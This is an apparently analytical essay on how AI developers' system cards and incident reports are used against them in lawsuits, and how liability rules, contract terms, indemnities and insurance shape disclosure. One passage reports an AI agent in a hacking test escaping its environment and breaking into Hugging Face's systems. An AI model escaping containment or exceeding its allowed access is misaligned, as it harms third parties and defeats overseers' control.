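A safety document that protects a developer against one claimant can help another claimant's case. For example, a warning about how a hiring model treats career breaks weakens the case of a customer that ignored it, but a rejected applicant who never saw the warning can use it to prove that the developer knew about the problem.

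### What a written record proves

In a negligence case, a test report written before the harm is strong evidence that the risk was foreseeable. It also supports a claim that the developer should have warned people. If the claim is that the developer misled the public, the claimant can compare its public statements with its staff's internal messages. Punitive damages usually depend on such records too, because the claimant must show something close to conscious disregard for safety.

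*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) is the classic American example of a company's safety tests being used against it. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy who was badly burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear-end collision. His lawyers had Ford's own crash tests, which showed that the fuel tank could rupture at fairly low speeds, and evidence that the company knew of cheap ways to protect it. The case for punitive damages would have been much weaker without the tests, even though the car would have been just as dangerous.

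If a developer leaves a bad result out of a system card, a claimant may still obtain it through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence. US federal rules allow discovery of any relevant material that is not privileged, as long as the request is proportionate. In late 2025 a judge in the New York copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers made to seek or give legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation, but neither protects the underlying facts.

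Published documents matter most at the start of a case. A claimant usually has to write a complaint that can survive a motion to dismiss before getting much discovery, and may have little to base it on except what the developer has made public. A candid system card can therefore help a claimant reach discovery and obtain the unpublished tests behind the card.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. Their *First Amended Complaint* relies heavily on OpenAI's own publications.

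The Raines' complaint cites the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025. According to the complaint, the card shows that GPT-4o, the model their son Adam had used, got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single prompt, but only 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The Raines conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it designed the model for long conversations, and that the perfect scores hid the danger.

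The card alone does not prove this. It does not list every test OpenAI ran before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and a failure rate on test conversations is not the rate among ordinary users. But the Raines can quote the 73.5% figure only because OpenAI applied a more realistic test to an old model, instead of comparing the two models on single prompts alone, and published the result. A business running a customer-service chatbot on GPT-4o would also have wanted that figure.

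The Raines also quote OpenAI's statement, posted on the day they sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". They treat this as an admission that OpenAI either found the flaw before launch and released the model anyway, or found it later and kept the model on the market. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but did not give a date, so the Raines have a reason to ask for records that would show when.

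Another part of the complaint compares successive versions of OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's behavior. From July 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024 OpenAI instead told it to give users "a space" to feel heard, and in February 2025 OpenAI removed the subject from its list of disallowed content. The Raines present these changes as the deliberate removal of a safeguard, and a deployer would look for the same changes in a change log.

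Some of the quotations fit the case less well. The Raines cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that statement was about a short-lived update that OpenAI released in April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. A court would have to decide what it shows about the version he used. The Raines also argue that OpenAI could have ended Adam's conversations, citing a transcript from the copyright litigation in which OpenAI explained how its models learn to stop before giving a harmful answer.

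Two complaints from June 2026 show that a company has little control over how others use its words. When Jan Leike, a departing safety leader, said that products had taken priority over safety, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) treats this reply as a hollow assurance, while the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which shares much of its text, presents it as agreement with Leike's criticism.

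### The attorneys general

State officials can sue under consumer protection laws, which usually do not require them to prove that a particular person relied on a false statement. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's page for parents and responds, "Not so." It then contrasts OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers with a series of deaths and violent crimes. It also objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

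Florida is mainly challenging reassuring statements, so more candour about errors would have weakened this part of its case. US courts also tend to treat broad statements of purpose as too vague to be deceptive. A developer's lawyers may therefore find it safest to cut specific promises and keep the vague ones, which would leave a deployer with less information.

A second dispute began with a safety test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model when an agent running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published an account of the incident, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues quoted repeatedly in a letter to Altman on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, similar tests and any staff concerns about safeguards, and warned that courts could punish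 it for losing them. They also told OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

The attorneys general had reasons beyond OpenAI's candour. The test had harmed another company, and they write that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agent only after Hugging Face had detected it and gone to the FBI. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Still, a developer reading the letter would learn that a frank account of a test can lead attorneys general to demand all the related records and an end to the testing.

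On 14 October, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face as evidence that agents can act against their users' intentions, and Iowa adds a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks and seek civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users.

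The sums at stake can be very large. Eight states sued OpenAI after Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

No court appears to have decided yet how much a system card or safety post proves. In the closest ruling, the judge let *Garcia* proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not test any evidence.

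### Investors as claimants

A developer with public shareholders can face similar claims from them. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. When the flaw became public, the share price fell and shareholders sued. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed part of the case to proceed, partly because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

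Internal safety records can push a listed developer towards disclosure. Once staff have written down that a model has a serious flaw, the company has to consider whether a general statement that its AI "may" contain flaws is still accurate. However, a developer could also respond by writing less down.

### Chosen ignorance

A developer may prefer not to look for a risk if having a record of it is dangerous. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell assumed that a firm can pay to learn about a danger before deciding what to do about it, and asked which liability rules would lead the firm to pay when the knowledge is worth its cost.

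Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $3,000,000 of harm. A test costs $200,000 and always finds the flaw if there is one. A repair costs $1,000,000 and removes the flaw. If the developer tests the model and repairs it only if the test finds the flaw, its expected cost is $200,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $700,000. If it does nothing, the expected harm is 0.5 × $3,000,000 = $1,500,000. Testing first is also cheaper than repairing the model without a test, which would cost $1,000,000.

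| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost if it tests | Developer's expected cost if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $700,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew | $700,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | $700,000 | $1,500,000 |

Under strict liability, a developer has reason to test because it pays for the harm whether or not it tested. If a court asks only whether the developer acted reasonably given what it knew, the developer is better off not knowing about the dangers. A third rule restores the incentive to test by making a developer that skipped a worthwhile test liable for the harm the test would have prevented. In principle, US law largely follows this third rule, because a maker's duty to warn extends to dangers it should have known about.

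The rule works only if courts apply it reliably. In the example, the developer will test only if it expects courts to hold it liable for an undiscovered flaw at least 47% of the time ($700,000 / $1,500,000). A claimant would have to prove that a suitable test existed, that a reasonable developer would have run it, and that it would have found the flaw. Proving this can be hard for new kinds of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the state of the art in modelling catastrophic AI risks, although the EU's code of practice calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods.

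Claimants already cite limited testing against developers. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into one week. The *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could produce dangerous outputs and that it had reduced its safety testing. So a developer that hopes ignorance will protect it also takes a risk. That risk is probably smaller than the risk of having a bad result and not acting on it, since ignorance rarely leads to punitive damages unless it was deliberate.

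### When a duty to disclose reduces testing

Forcing developers to publish their results can make them more likely to avoid learning about risks. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), assuming that a firm chooses whether to acquire information, that customers cannot see whether it did, and that a disclosure law covers only what the firm has learned.

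Suppose half of all models cause each staffing firm an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and the other half cause $60,000. Half of the developers can test their models, at a cost of $500,000, and the rest cannot. Each developer has 100 customers, who reduce what they pay by the loss they expect.

If disclosure is voluntary and every developer that can test does so, those with good results publish them. Two-thirds of the silent developers did not test, and their models cost each customer $40,000 on average. The other third tested and found a loss of $60,000. Customers therefore expect a silent developer's model to cost them (2 × $40,000 + $60,000) / 3, or about $46,667. A developer that tests has a 50% chance of being able to prove that its model will cost each customer $26,667 less than that. Across 100 customers, that chance is worth about $1,333,000, which is more than the $500,000 cost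 of the test.

If the law requires developers to publish whatever they find, a developer that tests has an equal chance of proving that the loss is $20,000 or having to disclose that it is $60,000. On average, customers will pay it the same as they would pay a developer that has not tested, so testing earns nothing extra and no developer does it.

The example leaves out one benefit of testing. If customers can use the results to avoid losses, they will pay something for them, and some developers will test even under a duty to disclose. Compulsory disclosure can still discourage testing, but it gives customers more of what developers do learn, so Polinsky and Shavell do not claim that voluntary disclosure is always better. They find the same trade-off under a negligence rule. Under strict liability it disappears, because the firm pays for the harm whatever customers believe.

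A law that requires both a particular test and publication of the result also avoids the problem. New York City took this approach with bias audits, though it gave employers too many ways to decide they were exempt.

### What lawyers do to incident reports

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence of how fear of litigation affects safety records. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. Companies often let outside lawyers direct the response to claim legal privilege over the investigation.

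A 2020 ruling helps explain these lawyers' precautions. Capital One's lawyers had hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate a breach that affected about 100 million Americans. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the plaintiffs because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

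Interviewees described lawyers who told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, restricted direct contact between investigators and the company's staff, and limited who could read the findings. Some told investigators not to write a final report. Lawyers also often refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police. The people responsible for preventing further breaches could therefore be left without a written account of what had happened.

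The interviews show that lawyers adopt these practices and why, but not how many breaches result from them. An AI developer's lawyers may be even more cautious, because the developer made the product in question, while a hacked company is partly a victim. If developers followed the same advice, a staffing firm that asked about a known failure might learn only that the developer had no written report on it.

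OpenAI has not retreated that far in public. The month after the attorneys general sent their letter, it disclosed six more cases of misbehaving models, and it has continued to publish long system cards. Some reasons to publish, such as reputation and regulation, have apparently outweighed the fear of lawsuits. But outsiders can count only the documents a developer publishes, so cuts to testing or internal record-keeping would be much harder to see.

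### Candour when the deployer pays

A developer risks least by disclosing a safety problem when someone else is liable for the harm. Suppose it discovers the bias behind the 100 staffing firms' losses of $4,000,000 a year. Under deployer liability, the developer owes none of that sum, so a document proving it knew about the bias would not increase what it owes. Disclosure might still lose it some customers.

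Now suppose applicants can recover from the developer if they prove that it was careless. Say they succeed in 10% of cases without a document showing what the developer knew, and in 30% with one. If losses stay the same, disclosure raises the developer's expected liability from $400,000 to $1,200,000. If the warning let the firms halve their losses, the developer's expected liability would be $600,000, still more than the $400,000 it would face without disclosing. Disclosure would reduce the developer's liability only if the warning prevented more than two-thirds of the losses.

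If the developer were strictly liable for every loss, the document would not affect the applicants' chances, and a warning that halved the losses would save the developer $2,000,000. On these numbers, a developer has most reason to stay silent when it is liable only for proven fault, which is roughly the rule in the United States for consumer injuries. This incentive to stay silent is a drawback of moving from deployer liability to a fault-based rule for developers, and it must be weighed against the stronger incentive to make the model safer.

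One developer can face several of these rules at once, because the same model may rank job applicants and run a chatbot used by teenagers. A claimant in a case like *Raine* can quote any document about that model. Limiting a document to business customers would not help much, since a court can order either side to produce it. The developer's lawyers will probably review a note to the staffing firm with such claimants in mind.

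Deployer liability also gives the deployer a reason to avoid learning about a model's flaws. The staffing firm's lawyer might advise it not to ask about known flaws unless it is prepared to act on the answer. Some New York employers seem to have followed this reasoning when they paid for bias audits and kept the results private. Not knowing would help the firm mainly in a negligence case, and only if a careful firm would not have asked.

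### Protected reporting

One remedy is to let companies report problems without being penalized for them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has given American pilots this kind of protection since 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

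*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar voluntary database for AI, run by the US standards agency NIST, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. It also recommends clearer liability rules and fewer obstacles to voluntary reporting. For major claims, it suggests that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report as a condition of settlement. Breach lawyers often try to prevent such reports.

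Anonymity would protect a typical deployer better than a major developer. Trout and colleagues note that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build, so readers could often guess which developer a report concerned. They would have much more trouble identifying one staffing firm among thousands. A database might therefore work best for reports from deployers, who have too few losses of their own to learn much from.

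Chemical regulation shows how much information companies may be holding back. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to cap penalties for companies that handed over studies of chemical risks they should already have reported. It received more than 10,000 studies. The companies had not told the regulator about this research, but they had done it despite the legal risk. That counts against the strongest version of the argument that companies avoid studying risks to limit their liability.

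Another option is to share the records once a case is over, when they can do the defendant little further harm. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled records of medical malpractice claims to develop safer practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. Settled AI cases could serve the same purpose if the parties did not keep them confidential. But the delay would be a serious drawback because a model may be out of use by the time the case closes.

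### Limits on use in evidence

Legislators can also stop claimants from using certain documents in court. US states that wanted federal money for road safety had to list their most dangerous sites, and they feared that crash victims would use the lists to sue them. Congress barred the lists from evidence. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld this protection but held that it did not cover information that other agencies had collected for their own purposes, such as police accident reports.

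Courts have been reluctant to create such protection themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to shield a shipowner's routine safety reviews from an injured sailor. It said companies have good reasons to carry out such reviews even if claimants might read them later, including avoiding accidents and the resulting lawsuits.

Broad protection would do more harm in AI cases than in road cases, because a crash victim can still use the police report, whereas an AI developer often holds the only record of how its model was tested. A narrower rule could bar claimants from using a warning to customers as proof of fault, but leave the underlying tests open to discovery. The developer would then lose less by warning customers, but would still have some reason not to run the tests.

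### Penalties for missing tests

To remove that reason, the law has to penalise developers for not testing too. Under US federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The rule does not cover a test that the developer never ran. A stronger rule would let the court presume that a recognised test would have revealed the flaw, unless the developer proved otherwise. The EU's new presumption of defect puts some of the same pressure on defendants that fail to produce evidence.

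In the earlier example, such a presumption would work if it raised the chance of liability for an undiscovered flaw above 47%. It would be unfair where experts still disagree about which test to run, as they do for catastrophic risks. It would suit hiring bias better, because auditors in New York already calculate selection rates by group, and a developer or integrator that markets a tool for ranking applicants can do the same. The presumption would also need to cover the quality of the test, or a developer could satisfy it by running the tool on a handful of invented résumés.

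## Disclaimers, liability caps, indemnities and insurance

Once a court decides who must pay an injured person, the contracts between the companies determine how much of the loss one can pass to another. A contract can also require a developer to share information. If liable customers push developers to disclose more, as the demand hypothesis predicts, their contracts should require some of that disclosure.

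Some people made the same prediction while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. They argued that the law need only bind businesses at the end of the supply chain, because small companies would then buy models only from developers that gave them enough information and guarantees. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) checked this argument against the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. None of the five made an enforceable promise about quality, reliability or accuracy. All supplied their services "as is", so customers accepted even faults they could not yet see. Anthropic's terms were the harshest, since API customers had to cover nearly any claim related to their use of its models, even if the customers had broken no rule.

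### The standard terms today

Some terms have improved since then. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, customers have to cover claims against Anthropic only if the claims relate to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks certain Anthropic rules. OpenAI promised in its May 2025 services agreement that its services would work as its documentation describes in all material respects. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports the same liability cap in the version dated 1 January 2026 and had recorded no later change by October. The table compares these terms with Google's cloud terms (2025).

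| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | Matches the documentation | None | None beyond specific terms such as uptime |
| Cap on what the developer owes | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Claims the developer covers, without a cap | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers, without a cap | Its application, its content, breaches of the agreement | Its inputs, breaches of usage rules | Its application, its data, breaches of usage rules |
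| Notice of changes | If an update materially reduces functionality | 30 days for prices and terms, none for models | 12 months before ending a service or breaking an API |
| Results of model safety tests | None promised | None promised | None promised |

Customers with more bargaining power can get better terms. Any contract that a customer has signed separately with Google overrides its standard terms, and Google gives US government buyers a 60-day warranty that its services will perform substantially as its written materials describe. In a 2024 version of its terms for government buyers, OpenAI agreed that material changes to its policies would not bind an agency that had not accepted them, though using a new service could count as acceptance.

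OpenAI's warranty lets customers enforce what its documentation says, which also gives OpenAI a reason to keep the documentation vague. A customer that measured a 10% gap between a model's scores for male and female job applicants could claim a breach if the documentation stated that the gap was within 2%, but would have nothing to enforce if the documentation did not mention hiring. The contract's definition of documentation determines whether the warranty covers statements in a system card.

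Google avoids this problem differently, by having customers agree that they have not relied on any statement outside the contract, even one that Google made carelessly. A customer that picked a Google model because of a figure in its model card would therefore struggle to recover anything if the figure turned out to be an honest mistake, though Google remains fully liable for fraud.

### A cap of $60,000

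Suppose each of the 100 staffing firms buys access directly from the developer and uses the model throughout its business. Each firm then pays $60,000 a year, instead of the $160 that ranking résumés alone would cost. If a firm loses $1,000,000 to a discrimination claim and the developer is at fault, a cap of 12 months' fees means the firm can recover only $60,000 from the developer and bears the other $940,000.

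With a 4% chance of such a loss, the developer can expect to pay each firm at most 0.04 × $60,000 = $2,400 a year. Halving the risk would cost the developer $1,000,000 and save it $1,200 per customer, or $120,000 across all 100 customers. Liability alone would justify the improvement only if the cap were above $500,000, which is more than eight years of fees, because 100 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $1,000,000.

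The firm still has reason to take care, because having a recruiter review rejections lowers the chance of a loss from 4% to 3%, which saves the firm 0.01 × $940,000 = $9,400 a year for $5,000 of work. So the firms review and the developer does nothing, and the total cost is $3,500,000 a year, the same as if the developer had no liability.

The firm may not recover even the $60,000, because it must first show that the developer broke a promise or was negligent. Anthropic expressly declines to promise that its models' outputs are accurate. All three developers also exclude liability for indirect losses, and a developer could argue that the money a firm paid to an applicant is an indirect loss.

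Caps have exceptions. OpenAI's does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and California law, which governs Anthropic's and Google's contracts with most American customers, does not let a company cap its liability for wilful injury. These exceptions give developers another reason not to test, because a developer that lied about a bias it had found could owe the whole loss, while one that never looked for the bias would usually keep its cap.

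The customer also indemnifies the developer. Suppose the integrator built the ranking tool on OpenAI's API, and a rejected applicant sued OpenAI over the tool and won $1,000,000. Because the claim relates to the integrator's application, OpenAI could ask the integrator to repay the full sum and OpenAI's legal fees. The liability cap would not limit this amount, because OpenAI's agreement exempts indemnities from the cap. Deployers and integrators can therefore end up paying under their contracts even when a court holds the developer liable.

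Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but Anthropic could argue that it covers an applicant's claim because the claim relates to a résumé, which is an input. Anthropic cannot claim reimbursement to the extent that the claim arises from its own violation of the law. Google, by contrast, extended its customers' indemnity in October 2026 to breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas. Colorado has banned some indemnities of this kind, and EU product liability law does not let contracts limit what an injured person can claim. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay, which for a small integrator may be very little.

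### Why developers cover copyright claims

Copyright is the main exception to these one-sided terms. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had promised some protection against intellectual property claims over AI output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The developer typically pays the customer's defence costs and any damages. Google Cloud covers claims about its training data as well as the output.

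When Microsoft extended its commitment to customers that build on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, it said it wanted to address their concerns about liability for infringement. This is good evidence for part of the demand hypothesis. Customers faced a liability they could not assess, and within months the leading developers offered to take it over. But customers got financial protection instead of information about which works the developers had used in training.

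A developer can make this promise more easily about copyright than about wrong or harmful output, because it chooses the training data and builds the filters that block copied text, and so controls much of the risk. The risk of a bad candidate ranking depends more on the job, the recruiter's instructions and whether anyone reviews the result.

Copyright owners have also sued developers directly. A developer that defends its customers takes on claims similar to those it is already fighting, and it gets to choose the lawyers and the arguments. By contrast, a developer that promised to cover discrimination would take on claims that current law mostly directs at employers.

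A single price per token would also be a problem for an indemnity covering harmful output, because it charges risky and safe customers the same. OpenAI and Anthropic instead make customers responsible for judging whether the output suits their purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also make customers responsible for the actions an agent takes for them.

The argument from control justifies only part of this allocation. If a model scores two résumés differently when only the names differ, the fault is in the model, and the developer is better placed than any customer to fix it. A narrow indemnity could cover only that fault. The two sides would have to agree on a test and record which version of the model the deployer used, which would also give deployers some of the information they lack.

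### Whether an indemnity signals quality

Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper, one of the sources of the unravelling argument, also dealt with warranties. A seller can show that its product is good by promising to pay if it fails, because the same promise would cost the seller of a bad product more.

In that argument, the three kinds of model have expected losses of $10,000, $40,000 and $60,000 a year for each firm. If a developer offered to cover all of a firm's discrimination losses for an extra $35,000 a year, it would gain $25,000 per customer with the best model, lose $5,000 with the middle one and lose $25,000 with the worst. The firm would accept, since without further information it expects to lose $36,667. Because only a developer with the best model would profit from the offer, the firm could also infer that it was getting the best model without seeing any test results.

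Exclusions weaken the signal. If they void the promise for 90% of losses, the promise costs the developer of the best model $1,000 per customer and the developer of the worst model $6,000. The difference shrinks from $50,000 to $5,000, so a developer with a bad model might make the promise to look as if its model were good.

Copyright indemnities have many such exclusions. OpenAI's does not apply if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature, lacked the right to use its input, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Nor does it apply if the customer modified the output or used it with other companies' products. Integrators routinely combine products, so on a literal reading they may have very little protection. Anthropic's similar exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

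Google's promise, as quoted in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, does not cover a customer that keeps using the output after a rights holder complains. It also covers only paid services. For Google's main models, Google Cloud limits the cover to generally available versions. OpenAI excludes beta services, and Microsoft excludes early previews.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires the most work. A business that builds a product on the Azure OpenAI service must instruct the model to avoid infringement and, for many uses, turn on certain filters. It must also test the product for copied material, keep a report of the results, and give the report to Microsoft if anyone makes a claim. Microsoft usually gives customers six months to meet a new condition.

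These conditions are partly justified. Only the customer can decide whether to keep a filter switched on, so it makes sense for the customer to bear the risk of switching it off. But the conditions also make the indemnity weaker evidence of the model's safety, because much of the protection comes from the customer's own work. The customer also reports on safety to the supplier.

Customers also have to watch for changes in what is covered. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) found that in June Microsoft removed the copyright commitment for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, from the main product terms without announcing it. The commitment still applied, but it appeared only on a separate documentation page, where Microsoft excludes the output of most external models that customers connect to the tool.

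The largest developers all offer a similar indemnity, so it does not help a customer choose between them. It may help more with smaller sellers. TermScout, a contract-data company, found that 33% of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, according to figures Stanford's CodeX centre published in March 2025. Even then, a customer may learn more from the indemnity about a company's ability to pay than about its model.

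### Terms that move information

A developer that refuses to accept more liability could still agree to tell its customers more. The confidentiality clauses in standard contracts already allow it to share test results privately. Once a year, for example, an OpenAI customer can request in writing the latest independent audit of the company's security controls, which the customer must keep confidential. The same report serves every customer, so each extra copy costs very little. A developer could in principle share a bias audit the same way, but none of the three developers promises to do so.

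A clause requiring notice of model changes would help the staffing firm most. OpenAI has to notify customers only if an update materially reduces functionality. An update that made a model penalize career breaks more heavily might not count, because every function would still work. After a notice, the customer has five business days to decide whether to terminate. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each résumé can check 480 in five eight-hour days, which gives a 38% chance of seeing a failure that affects one résumé in 1,000.

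Google's 12 months' notice would allow much more testing, but Google need not give it when replacing a service with a materially similar one, and a newer model may well qualify. A better clause for the firm would require the provider to identify each version, give the date of every change, and keep the old version available for at least the six weeks or so that a full test takes.

Customers can also miss changes in who supplies the model. Redress Compliance's *Why Microsoft's AI Terms Deserve Scrutiny in 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic became a subprocessor (a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf) for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January. Microsoft announced this in a routine update to its terms instead of alerting each business customer. In June, according to SAMexpert, Microsoft also moved its terms for models from companies such as xAI, Meta and Mistral to a page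 it can change without formal notice.

EU law already requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer without undue delay. Developers could accept a similar duty to tell their customers what they discover about their models and what incidents other customers report.

Audit rights are harder for developers to provide. All three developers forbid reverse engineering, so a customer that wants to examine more than a model's answers needs the developer's permission. A hundred separate audits would also burden the developer, and each would expose confidential material to more people. An auditor shared by many customers would solve most of this problem, as shared auditors already do for security.

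A staffing firm that uses a model to rank résumés may need the developer's help if a rejected applicant sues. The firm may have to show which version ranked the applicant's résumé and whether that version treats similar people alike. Under the standard terms, the developer has to help only with the intellectual property claims it has agreed to cover. A court can order the developer to produce documents, but by then the model may no longer be available. A cooperation clause could require the developer to preserve the version and run agreed tests on it.

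Customers also need a remedy when a developer breaches an information clause, and the liability cap usually limits that remedy too. If a developer promised to report known failures but cost the firm $1,000,000 by hiding one, the firm would still recover no more than $60,000 unless an exception such as fraud applied. Customers could ask for a higher cap on this promise, or a right to end the contract early without paying the rest of a minimum commitment.

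Stronger promises appear to be rare. TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 17% promised that their products would match their documentation. These figures don't measure how often buyers obtain test results or notices of model changes, which large customers may get in contracts that few outsiders see.

Anthropic's standard terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use its models, so that it can check compliance with its usage policy. These requests could help applicants if Anthropic used them to find firms that reject people without human review. But the terms don't require Anthropic to answer customers' questions about the models.

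### The integrator in the middle

A&O Shearman calls the company that builds on someone else's model the "squeezed middle". Its customers may demand strong protection on intellectual property, privacy and data use, but it may not be able to get the same protection from the developer.

In the running example, the integrator could owe its customers far more than it can recover from the developer. Suppose it promises each of its 100 staffing firms up to $60,000 towards a discrimination loss. It can then expect to pay 100 × 0.04 × $60,000 = $240,000 a year. If it pays the developer $160 per firm for the model, its fees total $16,000 a year, which is the most it could recover under a 12-month cap. It would have to bear the other $224,000 or charge the firms for it.

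Many integrators will prefer to promise less. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, tells customers that it does not test or verify the outputs of its AI features and that they should check these themselves. It also does not cover infringement claims over those outputs. A deployer that buys from such an integrator may therefore get no protection from it against copyright claims, even if the developer protects the integrator. The deployer must still follow the developer's rules, because IPsoft requires its customers to comply with third-party terms.

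Integrators have had some success in negotiating for information from suppliers. According to A&O Shearman, clauses that require suppliers to help their customers comply with regulation are heavily negotiated, and the duties they create are often detailed. A customer that has to explain its system to a regulator has a concrete list of questions, which may be easier to negotiate than a general request for openness.

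The largest integrators negotiate their own terms. In January 2026 ServiceNow, a business software company, signed a three-year agreement to use OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) says the terms were not public but reportedly included a revenue commitment from ServiceNow. A commitment like this gives an integrator bargaining power before it signs, but makes it harder to leave afterwards and may give it a financial reason to steer customers towards that developer's models. A&O Shearman advises companies to check whether their contracts deal with such conflicts of interest.

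### What insurers cover and whom they question

Insurance could spread the losses and also solve part of the information problem. An insurer that covered all 100 staffing firms would see every claim, so it could look for patterns, compare models and charge less to firms that use the safer ones.

The insurer may face many claims at once. Its expected payments are $4,000,000 a year, but if one update to the shared model caused a loss at every firm, it would owe $100,000,000. Insuring more firms makes the yearly total from ordinary accidents more predictable, but it does much less to spread the risk from a model they all use.

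Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including cover for professional mistakes.

An exclusion's effect depends on the type of policy. General liability insurance mainly covers physical injury, property damage and a few wrongs such as defamation, so Verisk's exclusions would matter little to a staffing firm accused of discrimination. Firms usually insure against discrimination claims through employment practices liability cover. An exclusion like Berkley's could hurt the integrator more, because a client's claim that the integrator's ranking tool failed would normally fall under professional liability.

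Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The AI Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with testing against its own standard. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for the performance guarantees that AI sellers give their customers.

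Munich Re's approach comes closest to the signal that Grossman described. The seller wants the cover, so it has reason to show the insurer its test results. Customers do not see the results, but they get a promise from a seller whose insurer has examined the risk and will lose money if it misjudged that risk. The approach works best for a system with one measurable task, such as ranking résumés, so it suits integrators better than developers of general-purpose models.

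An insurer usually questions the company buying the policy. The staffing firm's insurer can ask which tool the firm uses, whether recruiters review rejections and whether anyone has audited the results. But the insurer has no contract with the developer and no right to the developer's records. If the firm doesn't know what the developer found in testing, the insurer probably won't either, and it may charge more or refuse cover. Underwriting therefore puts direct pressure on developers mainly when they buy insurance themselves.

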